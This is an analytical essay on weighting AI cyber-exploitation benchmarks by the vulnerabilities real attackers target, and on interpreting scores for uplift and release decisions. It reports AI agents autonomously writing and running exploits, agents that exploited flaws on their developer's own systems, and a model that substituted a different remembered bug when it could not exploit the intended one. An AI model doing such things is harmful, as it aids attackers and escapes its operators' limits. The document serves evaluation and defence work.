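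An effective sample of 344 is still fairly large, but it shrinks much more when an attacker's main target is a small part of the benchmark. If 90 percent of an attacker's exploitation were in a category with ten tasks and the other 888 tasks shared the remaining 10 percent, the effective sample size would be about 12. Reporting that the model had attempted 898 tasks would then greatly overstate the evidence. Reweighting CyberBinGym to the CVE shares reduces its effective sample size from 100 tasks to about 72. This gives Codex's reweighted score of 18.2 percent a margin of error of about nine points either way, which is far larger than the 1.8-point change from 20 percent.

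Kish's formula is an approximation that assumes results vary about as much in every category and tasks are unrelated. If five tasks come from the same program and a model has learned one trick that works on all of them, they provide less evidence than tasks from five separate programs would. The formula also measures only random error, so it doesn't account for bias from an uncovered share or from bugs that are too easy.

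### Bugs whose exploits are already public

A benchmark developer might try to avoid reweighting by choosing CVEs that many attackers have exploited. This would make the tasks more realistic but also fill the benchmark with famous bugs. A bug could qualify for VulnCheck's list of routinely targeted vulnerabilities by having at least 20 public exploits. Researchers have often written detailed explanations of such bugs too, and a model may have seen both the explanations and the exploits in training. Its success rate would then partly measure memory and overestimate how often it could exploit a bug that an attacker has just found.

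The size of this effect is uncertain. Heldt and colleagues tested agents in five software environments that had no public solutions. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. The fifth was a protocol variant they had constructed. The average attack score in each environment was between 0.19 and 0.60 out of 1. By comparison, the three systems tested on the 209 disclosed memory bugs succeeded on 161 to 201 of them, or 77 to 96 percent.

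Memory may not explain this gap, because the tasks and the models also differed. The nonpublic tasks gave partial credit for specific objectives, while the disclosed ones only required an agent to reproduce visible effects, with crash diagnostics to help. Heldt and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of difficulty, scoring and the choice of systems. They also point out that a flaw without a public solution could still be in a model's training data. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how much exposure raises scores, but they show that agents that do very well on public bugs may not do so on new ones.

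The order of the models also changed. In the revised ExploitGym, Claude Code with GLM-5.3 exploited 130 of the 869 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 293. In the nonpublic environments, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.59 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13. The reversal may have little to do with training data, because GLM-5.3 used different agent software in the two tests and five environments are far too few to rank models.

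Exposure can also vary between a benchmark's categories, so reweighting them can change how much it affects the result. Wang and colleagues argue that memory is a limited problem for ExploitGym because complete solutions to its tasks are not widely available. But some of its kernel tasks come from kernelCTF, a Google programme whose entries include working exploits and detailed write-ups. The spyware-like mix triples the weight of the kernel category, so any help the models got from those write-ups would count three times as much.

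Some successes clearly required more than recall. For one V8 bug, CVE-2023-6702, the known public exploits worked only some of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time, using a technique that one of ExploitBench's developers had privately discussed and rejected as too complex. The model could still have learned about the bug itself from public sources.

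Evaluators can reduce the problem by using only bugs that became public after the models' training data ended. Cheng and colleagues did this with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. They used 12 attacks reported after every tested model's cutoff date, and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 when it had eight attempts at each. This is good evidence that it can exploit unfamiliar bugs of this kind, but with such a small sample its true success rate could be as low as about 74 percent. Smart contracts also have little in common with the products that the four attackers mostly exploit.

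Doing the same for a ransomware crew would also leave few tasks. VulnCheck linked 39 new CVEs to such crews in 2025. If these were spread evenly over the year, about 20 would remain for a model whose training data ended in mid-2025, and several of those would be in closed-source products.

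## Whether past exploitation predicts AI-assisted exploitation

A reference distribution describes past attacks, most of which people carried out with little or no help from AI, while an uplift evaluation is about attacks that people would carry out with AI. Matching a benchmark to the vulnerabilities that ransomware crews exploited in 2025 is therefore useful only if the crews would exploit roughly the same ones once they had a capable model.

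### The argument from stable motives

The argument for using past exploitation as a guide is that attackers' reasons for choosing a target often last for years. Firewalls, for example, face the internet, lead into valuable networks and rarely run monitoring software, regardless of how exploits are written. On this view, AI makes exploits easier to write but doesn't change these reasons, so attackers with AI will break into the same kinds of product more quickly or more often, and each kind's share of attacks will stay about the same.

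Some evidence suggests that the reasons last. Enterprise products accounted for 46 percent of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted in 2024 and 48 percent in 2025. They also saw FIN11 or associated clusters exploit zero-days in four of the five years from 2021 to 2025. The group exploited different products over that time but kept going after large stores of other companies' data.

Over longer periods, attackers with the same motives have exploited very different products. Spies still want access to ministries and companies, but they have largely moved from exploiting Microsoft Office to exploiting edge devices and business servers. A distribution of exploited vulnerabilities can therefore be badly out of date after ten years, even without AI.

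AI also gives attackers some new reasons to attack. Many companies now run software that connects their systems to AI models and stores the keys to paid accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Mandiant dealt with several break-ins in 2026 where attackers ran AI models at the victim's expense, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. Criminals also resell this access. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026) describes an attacker who exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway to AI models, to turn restricted keys into full administrator access.

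VulnCheck counted 28 newly exploited CVEs in AI products in the first half of 2026, about 6 percent of its total. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers have confirmed only a handful of exploited vulnerabilities in AI-related software, and no zero-days in AI infrastructure. VulnCheck's catalogue is much larger overall, which probably explains most of the difference. VulnCheck also saw attacks using 10 of the 28 on vulnerable machines that it keeps online. AI products are therefore a real but still small new category, and ignoring them would not yet distort a reference distribution much.

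### Cheaper exploits can change the shares

The more serious objection is that each vulnerability type's share of past exploitation also reflects how easy its exploits were to develop. If AI makes memory corruption exploits easy to develop, an attacker who now prefers simple injection bugs may switch to memory corruption even if their motives haven't changed.

Suppose an espionage group wants to break into ten organisations (the numbers are invented). Each runs different products, so no exploit works twice. The group can exploit an injection bug in each organisation's firewall for $25,000 or a memory corruption bug in its mail server for $100,000. Either is worth the money, and the group picks whichever has the higher value after subtracting the cost. Access to the mail server is always worth more, because the group can read the email immediately. The extra value rises in steps of $10,000,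 from $10,000 at the first organisation to $100,000 at the tenth.

The mail server exploit costs $75,000 more, so the group chooses it at only the three organisations where the extra value is $80,000 or more. Lower costs change this:

| Effect of AI | Cost of firewall exploit | Cost of mail server exploit | Through the firewall | Through the mail server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25,000 | $100,000 | 7 | 3 |
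| Only memory corruption gets cheaper | $25,000 | $60,000 | 3 | 7 |
| Both costs fall by half | $12,500 | $50,000 | 3 | 7 |
| Both costs fall by $20,000 | $5,000 | $80,000 | 7 | 3 |
| Only injection gets cheaper | $5,000 | $100,000 | 9 | 1 |

The group's motives are the same in every row. If only memory corruption becomes easier to exploit, a benchmark based on the group's past would weight memory corruption at 30 percent, while the group would now use it for 70 percent of its break-ins. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is 0.4, which is larger than the distance between the distributions of product types that ransomware crews and named threat actors exploit.

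Halving both costs has the same effect, because it saves $50,000 on the expensive exploit and only $12,500 on the cheap one. The shares would stay the same at every organisation only if AI saved about the same amount of money on each exploit, which is unlikely when one takes far more expert work than the other.

If the memory corruption bug were in the firewall instead of the mail server, the bug classes would shift just as much, but every break-in would still go through a firewall. Past exploitation is therefore probably a better guide to the types of product attackers will target than to the bug classes they will exploit. It is still an imperfect guide to products, because AI may reduce the work of exploitation more for software whose source code and patches anyone can read.

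Costs seem to have changed attackers' choices before. Better defences have made browser exploits more expensive, which may partly explain the fall in browser zero-days, since spyware customers presumably wanted people's messages as much as ever. This evidence is weak because attackers may just be hiding these exploits better, but it suggests that attackers could use more browser zero-days again if costs fell a lot.

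### Exploitation counts for 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation and the types of vulnerability that people discover. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives Google's counts, which are the most recent: 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026 and 127 in all of 2025.

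Zero-days and n-days together rose from about 11 a month to about 18. Zero-days alone rose from 8 to 11, so n-days account for a little over half of the increase. Much of the rise in zero-days came in August, which had 22, while the other seven months averaged only about 9.

In *Google*, Greig (2026) reports that researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare product versions and turn patches into exploits, because this is easier than finding new zero-days. The number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month also doubled between January and August, giving attackers many more bugs to choose from, so more exploitation would be unsurprising even if no attacker used AI.

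VulnCheck's figures show less change. About 200 CVEs had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. But these figures end in June, so they don't include the August jump.

These totals don't show whether attackers changed their mix of targets. Infosecurity Magazine reports that edge and security appliances made up 14 percent of the vulnerabilities in Google's count for 2026. In Google's review of 2025, edge devices made up 16 percent of the zero-days, and security and networking products made up 23 percent. The share either changed little or fell by more than a third, depending on which 2025 category is the better match. The 2026 figure also includes n-days, so it isn't directly comparable with either 2025 figure.

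The increase in the seriousness of the exploited bugs was clearer. Google rated 75 of the 141 (53 percent) as high risk, compared with 28 of the 127 (22 percent) in 2025. Attackers may have become more able to exploit serious bugs, or researchers may have published more of them. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Half of the vulnerabilities that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others. Google attributes this largely to researchers pointing their AI agents at important software.

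Defenders' use of AI can therefore change what attackers exploit, even if the attackers have no AI themselves. Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a command injection bug in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven. The attackers may not have needed AI, because command injection is a simple kind of bug.

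### Exploitation of AI-discovered CVEs

VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 CVEs discovered with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3 percent) by mid-2026. VulnCheck compares this with a rate of 1.4 percent for all vulnerabilities and finds no sign that attackers prefer the AI-discovered ones.

These two rates measure different things. VulnCheck got 1.4 percent by dividing the 495 CVEs with new evidence of exploitation by the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the same six months. But many of the 495 were years old. Only about 190 to 350 could have been published in those six months, so the exploitation rate for new CVEs was roughly 0.5 to 1 percent.

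If most of the AI-discovered CVEs were also new, the 1.3 percent is somewhat higher than the rate for comparable bugs. But with only 14 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent, so attackers could be just as likely to exploit AI-discovered bugs as any others, or twice as likely.

The 14 vulnerabilities are in products including Windows, the Linux kernel, BeyondTrust's software, the website software Ghost and the map server GeoServer. None of the products VulnCheck names is a firewall or home router. This probably reflects where researchers looked for vulnerabilities, as many of the products are open source.

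A bigger problem is that we can learn little from the list about the bugs attackers find. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the list combines vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic's Project Glasswing with data from a Berkeley research group. These are mostly bugs that somebody reported so that the developer could fix them. An attacker who finds a bug with AI has a strong reason to keep it private. If criminals had secretly found 50 bugs with AI and exploited all of them, VulnCheck's figure could still be 14 out of 1,061. Even if someone later caught the criminals using one of these bugs, its CVE entry would normally credit whoever reported it, and people might never learn that AI had helped find it.

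The list also misses most of what defenders find. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, but VulnCheck could trace only 126 to published CVEs, one of which attackers had exploited. Google's researchers say that CVE records have no standard label for AI discovery, and that cloud companies often fix AI-discovered bugs in their own systems without requesting a CVE.

VulnCheck concludes that AI-assisted discovery has so far had a "real but modest" effect and favours defenders. The 14 cases are reasonable evidence that publishing AI-discovered bugs hasn't caused a wave of attacks on them, but very weak evidence about whether attackers who use AI will exploit the same mix of bugs as before.

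### What attackers have exploited with AI

Reports of attackers using AI are more relevant. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. Its November update describes an AI system called exploit_agent, which Google's analysts found on an exposed server. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the patched flaw, then writes and runs an exploit, all without human help.

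| Attackers | Software | Bug | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of criminals | Open-source web administration tool | Logic flaw in two-factor login | Zero-day exploit, probably never used successfully |
| UNC2814 | TP-Link router firmware and a file-transfer protocol | Looking for ways to run code without a login | Research only |
| Unknown, August 2026 | PaperCut print management | Authentication bypass and unsafe loading of code | Campaign against hundreds of organisations |
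| Operator of exploit_agent | Popular web applications | Flaws that patches reveal | Stolen data on the operator's server |

The PaperCut campaign had the most victims or attempted victims. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) reports that it took place four days after the bugs became public. The attackers apparently used a language model to write and test the exploit and select targets. IT-Administrator attributes this account to GreyNoise, which considers AI use likely but not certain.

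None of the four cases involves a phone or browser, and none of the bugs Google identifies is a memory corruption bug. At first this seems to support the argument from history, because criminals have long attacked web software and spies have long been interested in routers. Google also found that the AI-assisted intrusions worked in familiar ways, through stolen passwords and unpatched systems, but faster and on a larger scale.

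However, the same cases could occur if AI has changed how much effort exploits require relative to one another. Web applications are easy to obtain and test, so attackers would probably start with them either way. The cases are therefore little help in deciding between the two views.

The criminals' zero-day suggests that AI may be making logic flaws easier to find. A developer had written an exception into the program that contradicted its two-factor check, so someone who already had a valid password could skip the second step. Fuzzers look for crashes, and many other automatic tools look for dangerous functions, so neither would easily find this flaw. Google thinks language models are better at finding it because they can work out what the developer intended. If so, AI could move attackers towards logic flaws as well as memory corruption. Benchmarks built from fuzzing archives would then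 become less representative of the bugs attackers exploit, even if they match them well today.

Google's list of cases is also selective. The company can see what people ask its own Gemini models, and it recognised the criminals' exploit partly from the textbook layout, many explanatory comments and invented severity score. An attacker who runs a private model and deletes the comments would be much harder to identify, so spyware vendors and the more careful espionage groups are probably underrepresented. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals made mistakes that likely interfered with their zero-day exploit, so they may not have been very skilled.

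Google found that current AI attack frameworks give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to detect. Espionage groups therefore have more reason than botnet operators to avoid them, so past shares might stay accurate for longer for espionage groups. But suspected Chinese groups are already experimenting with these frameworks, and one has been building its own. APT45, a North Korean group, has sent thousands of prompts to analyse CVEs and check whether known exploits work, which could give it many more working exploits for the same kinds of target.

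Much AI-written exploit code still fails. After developers patched two PHP flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that did not work. Like the earlier fake exploits, they are weak evidence about attackers who test their code.

### What would show a shift

The clearest evidence that AI had changed exploitation would be a shift in the classes of bug that one kind of attacker exploits in one type of product after capable models became widely available. If ransomware crews kept attacking firewalls but moved from authentication bypasses to memory corruption, the reason would probably be a change in the effort required rather than in their motives. A count that pools all attackers can't show this, because the share of each bug class also changes when one kind of attacker becomes more active.

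A year of data would reliably reveal only a large change in the share of ransomware CVEs that are memory corruption bugs. That share is about 10 percent in the available data, or about four bugs in a year with 39 new ransomware CVEs, as in 2025. If the share stayed at 10 percent, chance would produce eight or more about 4 percent of the time, so eight would be fairly good evidence of a shift. But if the share doubled to 20 percent, there would be eight or more in a year only about half the time. Several related bugs in one product could also be mistaken for a shift unless researchers count them as one case.

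Even a clear change might have a cause other than AI, such as a new defence against injection bugs or defenders publishing a large batch of memory corruption bugs. AI would be a more likely cause if the change appeared first among attackers known to use it, or if attackers who had always copied public exploits began using private ones of their own.

CISA's catalogue is becoming harder to use for this purpose because it now partly records the behaviour of AI systems. In August 2026 the agency added a Linux kernel flaw and a JFrog flaw that OpenAI's AI agents had exploited, according to *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (Kovacs, 2026). *米当局、悪用カタログにLinux脆弱性など3件を追加* (Security NEXT, 2026) describes the Linux flaw as an out-of-bounds write, so it would count towards a rise in memory corruption even if none of the four kinds of attacker had exploited it.

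CISA listed three more Linux kernel flaws in September, and SC Media's *CISA adds Linux kernel flaws to exploited vulnerabilities catalog* (2026) found no information about how anyone had exploited them. Researchers who want to detect a shift should therefore use only entries they can attribute to a particular attacker, which leaves even fewer cases.

Investigators could use captured servers to answer this without waiting for a year of new CVEs. A framework like exploit_agent may leave a record of every bug it tried, including those it failed to exploit. If investigators could also establish which bugs the operator attacked before adopting the framework, they could compare the two distributions directly.

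## Which distribution suits which question about uplift

The right reference distribution depends on the decision it will inform. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs different information from an agency choosing which products to warn companies about. An evaluator can pool all attackers, use the attacker in the developer's own risk rules, weight attackers by the harm they do, or use the attacker the model would help most. The evaluator can also measure general exploitation skill without reference to any attacker.

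### Pooling every attacker to warn defenders

A hospital rarely knows who will attack it next, so a catalogue that mixes all attackers is a sensible starting point for its defence. If tests showed a new model could exploit most of the bugs in VulnCheck's latest half-year list, a national cyber agency could tell everyone to patch faster without working out who would use the model first.

A pooled list mostly describes detected attackers and bugs with CVE numbers. Google's and VulnCheck's lists differ so much that two agencies relying on different ones could issue quite different warnings about the same model.

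An organisation with a good idea of its likely attackers should use a narrower distribution. In their VulnGym simulation, Della Penna and colleagues set a defender with limited time for patching against an attacker that learns by trial and error how to do the most damage. Each CVE becomes available to the attacker on its real publication date. They found that patching by severity score alone has shortcomings and that considering each machine's importance helps. They conclude that a patching policy should also fit the attacker's behaviour. This supports the idea that a defender gains by knowing the attacker, but it is weak evidence of how much, because the study simulated only two attackers.

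### The attacker in the developer's own rules

Large AI developers publish rules about which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. For a release decision, it makes sense to compare benchmarks with the vulnerabilities exploited by the attacker in the developer's rules, if they describe one, because the developer has promised to guard against that attacker and outsiders can check whether it did.

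Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons according to who the model helps. One threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. For that team, the baseline is what it could do with only the best AI models of 2023. An evaluator could recruit people who roughly fit either description and measure what they achieve with and without the model.

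The cyber thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mostly describe targets. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating the exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It reaches "Critical" if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity and write working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

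A vulnerability's operational relevance depends on the attacker. A command injection bug in an old D-Link router is useful to a botnet operator but almost worthless to a spyware vendor. The wording of the Critical level excludes most of what botnets exploit, because old home routers are not hardened and are rarely critical systems. A model could therefore help botnet operators a great deal without reaching Critical, though it might reach High, which covers a large increase in the volume of existing attacks.

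OpenAI's general rule for which risks to track is also hard to apply without naming an attacker. A risk must be "net new", meaning that the outcome isn't already possible at that scale, at that cost or "by that threat actor" with existing tools, such as those of 2021. A working iPhone exploit would be new for most ransomware crews but not for Intellexa.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, does specify a type of attacker in Tier 2. That tier closely resembles High but adds "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". This wording excludes most state espionage groups but could still mean a ransomware crew, a botnet operator or a small spyware vendor, which exploit very different products. Tier 3 repeats the Critical wording and doesn't specify an attacker.

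In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI explains High in another way, as remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. Stealth matters much more to spies than to botnet operators, so an evaluator could reasonably pick different reference distributions for the same level, depending on which document they read. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, so the wording may change soon.

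#### Whether the tests match the wording

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rates as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on these targets, among others:

| Test | Targets | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 V8 bugs | 100% | Not stated |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs to analyse without source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
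| Sandbox Bench | 22 runtimes, file parsers and network proxies | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Expert-led tests | A hardened browser and an operating-system kernel | Exploited both | Not stated |

The expert-led tests most closely match the Critical wording. Astra received source code, common research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but no ideas from the supervising experts. After 29 hours it had a working exploit chain for a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual defences, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the chain to the official release. It exploited the kernel within 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the browser chain ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file, and that the kernel exploit gave an ordinary user full control.

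This is strong evidence that Astra can exploit some hardened products, but weaker evidence that it can exploit "many". Irregular, the security company that ran FrontierCyber, used Astra to find zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The difference may be due to the targets or to how much time and computing power Astra had.

These tests are most informative about spyware vendors, whose exploit chains typically run from a browser to a kernel. None of the targets OpenAI identifies is a corporate firewall, VPN gateway or home router, though some of Irregular's unnamed hardware could be. OpenAI has also dropped CVE-Bench because models now do too well on it. That is sensible for a test that no longer distinguishes between models, but CVE-Bench consists of web applications, which are closer than V8 to what ransomware crews exploit.

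The system card's threat model covers both well-resourced attackers and smaller groups, and describes three disasters: a self-spreading exploit against a widely used system, the disruption of industrial or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. The browser and kernel tests are mainly relevant to the self-spreading exploit. Banks and power companies use browsers and operating systems too, but an attacker would often have to get through a firewall or into specialised software first.

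This gap mattered little for Astra, because success against a few hardened products was enough for OpenAI to apply its strictest safeguards. It would matter much more if a model had failed, because failures against a browser and a kernel would not show that the model was safe around firewalls. A developer can therefore reasonably add safeguards after two successes, but needs wider test coverage before releasing a model with fewer safeguards.

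### Weighting attackers by harm

A released model may be available to all four kinds of attacker at once, which is a good reason to combine them. If $h_a$ is attacker $a$'s share of the total harm and $p_a(c)$ is that attacker's reference distribution, the combined distribution is

$$p_H(c) = \sum_a h_a\, p_a(c)$$

The combined score is then the average of the attackers' separate scores, with the same weights. A developer could use it to make a release decision or to choose which kinds of misuse its safeguards should cover first.

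There is no agreed way to choose the weights. Ransomware costs companies money, espionage exposes government secrets, and spyware can lead to a journalist's imprisonment. Suppose a model exploits 60 percent of the bugs a spyware vendor uses and 5 percent of those other attackers use. The combined score is about 8 percent if spyware accounts for 5 percent of the harm, and 27 percent if it accounts for 40 percent.

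Weighting attackers by OpenAI's definitions of serious harm would give spyware vendors almost no weight. The *Preparedness Framework* concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Spyware on one activist's phone meets neither threshold, yet OpenAI's browser and kernel tests resemble a spyware vendor's work more than any other attacker's.

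The harm an attacker does now can also be a poor guide to how much harm a model would add. A group that does little damage today because it can't write exploits would get a small weight, even if the model gave it that ability. Evaluators should therefore publish each attacker's score separately, so that others can apply their own weights.

### The worst case, for limits on access

A company that sells access to a model often can't tell who a user works for. If its limits have to stop every attacker, it makes sense to plan for the one with the highest score. Averaging the scores could hide a serious danger, as in the spyware example, where a 60 percent success rate became a combined score of 8 percent.

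OpenAI's restrictions on Astra broadly follow this cautious approach. OpenAI said it would at first give the model's advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that seem riskier. OpenAI can apply these limits without knowing whether a user is a spy or a botnet operator.

Taken literally, though, a worst-case rule would restrict every model if the benchmark has no tasks for some attacker, because the highest possible score for that attacker would be 100 percent, even for a model that can barely write code. Evaluators could apply the rule only to attackers whose target products the benchmark mostly covers, but they should then list the others as untested.

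The highest score is also likely to be too high by chance. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 20 separate sets of 50 bugs, one set for each attacker, and the model's true success rate is 10 percent on every set. The highest of the 20 scores would average about 18.5 percent. Dividing attackers more finely makes this worse, because each attacker has fewer bugs and there are more scores to pick from. Evaluators can limit the problem by choosing a few attackers in advance and repeating the test with new bugs for the one with the highest score.

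### No attacker at all, for comparing models

Someone who only wants to know which of two models is better at exploitation may not need a reference distribution. They could treat exploitation as a general skill, like playing chess, and measure how hard a problem each model can solve. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a ladder with four levels: finding a vulnerability, triggering it, exploiting it to run unauthorised code, and achieving an attacker's goal, such as stealing data.

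A ladder of exploitation steps can give earlier warning than a success rate. In ExploitBench's original tests, several public models could not run their own code in V8 but did gain controlled access to memory inside its sandbox. Counting only complete exploits would have given these models the same score as a model that couldn't trigger any bug.

The case for a ladder is much stronger if models that improve on one kind of software also improve on others. ExploitGym's results for seven models, with defences off, are the best available test. These percentages come from the counts that Wang and colleagues published:

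| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 20.6% | 20.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.7% | 14.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.3% | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |

The models rank in a similar order in every column. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.84 between ordinary programs and V8, 0.93 between ordinary programs and the kernel, and 0.78 between V8 and the kernel. These figures are rough because there are only seven models, and four of them hardly ever succeeded. Some of the agreement may also reflect how readily each model stops. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that a bug was not exploitable,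 which would lower their scores on every kind of software.

A model's V8 score indicates roughly where it ranks on the kernel, but not how dangerous it is there. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, successes almost doubled on ordinary programs and V8 but rose from 1 to 22 on the kernel. GPT-5.4 exploited one-sixteenth as many kernel bugs as its V8 rate would suggest, while GPT-5.5 exploited about three-quarters as many.

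Another test for a general skill is whether models exploit the same bugs, but the evidence from it is weak. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 91 of the 120 bugs that GPT-5.5 exploited. If all 898 bugs were exploitable and the models' successes were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of about 21, which suggests that the same bugs are easy for both models. But many of the bugs may be impossible to exploit. If only the 239 that some model exploited in any of the runs were possible, chance alone would give an overlap of about 79.

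ExploitGym consists mostly of memory errors, so it also can't show whether skill with memory corruption carries over to injection or authentication bypasses. The other evidence is mixed. In firmware tests by He and colleagues, agents were less than half as good at locating authentication bypasses as buffer overflows. Heldt and colleagues found that which of two models did better depended on the class of memory error. On Sandbox Bench, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three categories, but it exploited four of five runtimes and only five of 14 file parsers. With so few targets, the difference between runtimes and parsers could be chance.

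At the top of the ladder, the software around the model can matter more than the model. Yan describes a test on 40 simulated company networks in which Claude Sonnet 4 reached important data in 3 with one agent system and in 37 with another. The second system let the model plan in broad steps and gave the technical work to specialised agents. Comparing models at this level makes sense only if they use the same agent system.

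Ladder benchmarks can also saturate. Astra gets full marks on ExploitBench even at its lowest effort setting, so its score can't show whether another model is better. OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated because Astra sometimes recalled old bugs. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended V8 bug, then recalled another from 2024 and exploited that instead.

Models' success rates rise together closely enough for a ladder to be useful for comparing models that are far apart, but not for ranking nearly equal models or predicting success on a product that nobody has tested. This may be enough for a buyer choosing between general-purpose coding agents, but it is not enough for deciding whether to release a model.

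### One set of scores, three conclusions

Suppose a developer decides in advance that a success rate above 10 percent is alarming and one below 10 percent is reassuring (the limit is invented). It then applies the rule to Claude Mythos Preview's ExploitGym results with defences off:

| Attacker | Covered share | Score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware vendor with Intellexa's mix | All, with stand-ins | 15.8% | Alarming |
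| Invented crew that needs only Linux kernel bugs | All | 6.2% | Reassuring |
| Espionage group with half its bugs in appliances | Half | 8.7% to 58.7% | No finding |
| RondoDox's operators | Almost none | 0% to almost 100% | No finding |

The hypothetical crew buys access to Linux servers as an ordinary user and needs kernel bugs to take full control of them. The result for this crew is only just reassuring, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 11 percent.

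The alarming result depends on treating all of Intellexa's browser bugs as V8 bugs and all its other bugs as Linux kernel bugs. If only the five bugs that are actually in V8 count as covered, two thirds of the bugs are uncovered, so the score could be anywhere from 6.8 to 73.5 percent. That range is too wide to support a conclusion either.

A developer who wanted to release this model could accurately quote the 6.2 percent, while a critic could just as accurately quote the 15.8 percent. Choosing the attacker before running the tests would make such selective quotation harder.

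### Why a high score isn't uplift

Even a score that fits the attacker perfectly measures only what the model can exploit. Let $s$ be the share of an attacker's bugs that the model can exploit and $b$ the share that the attacker can already exploit. If the attacker uses whichever exploit works, the uplift $U_p$ is the share that the model can exploit and the attacker can't. Its size depends on how much the two sets of bugs overlap, but it must satisfy

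$$\max(0,\; s-b) \;\le\; U_p \;\le\; \min(s,\; 1-b)$$

With invented rates, the attacker with the highest score can gain very little:

| Attacker | Model's score | Attacker without the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware vendor | 60% | 80% | 0 to 20 points |
| Botnet operator | 95% | 90% | 5 to 10 points |
| Ransomware crew without its own exploits | 40% | 5% | 35 to 40 points |

The botnet operator's bugs are the easiest for the model, but most of them already have public exploits. The vendor already employs people who can exploit browsers and kernels. The ransomware crew gains the most despite having the lowest score, and this holds however the sets of bugs overlap. Such a crew is plausible because some ransomware crews keep their working exploits private and others don't have them.

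The vendor's gain could be larger than the formula allows, because a person and a model together may exploit bugs that neither could exploit alone. OpenAI notes that people normally direct agents in this kind of research, suggesting places to look and steering them away from dead ends, but it deliberately ruled out such guidance in its expert-led tests. Wang and colleagues point out that skilled attackers could finish exploits that an agent had only partly built. The lower levels of a ladder are therefore more useful to a spyware vendor than to a botnet operator, who needs an exploit that already works.

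The result also depends on the date of the baseline. OpenAI's rule about new risks gives the tools of 2021 as an example of a baseline. Attackers can now copy many exploits that were not public then, so measuring uplift from 2021 would credit the model with help they can get elsewhere. The baseline for deciding whether a release adds risk now should be what attackers could do just before the release, including with other AI models.

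### What an evaluation report should state

A reader can judge a claim about attackers only if the evaluator names the attacker and explains where the reference distribution came from. The evaluator should also state the period the distribution covers, because older exploitation can involve products that hardly anyone uses now, and the unit it counts, because one spyware chain may count as several CVEs. The share of the distribution that the benchmark doesn't cover should appear next to the score, since it can change the conclusion.

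Results under at least two distributions would show how much depends on the choice of attacker. Applied to Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitGym with defences off, a short statement could look like this:

| Item | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Intellexa | State espionage groups |
| Source | Google's list of zero-days linked to the company | Google's review of zero-days |
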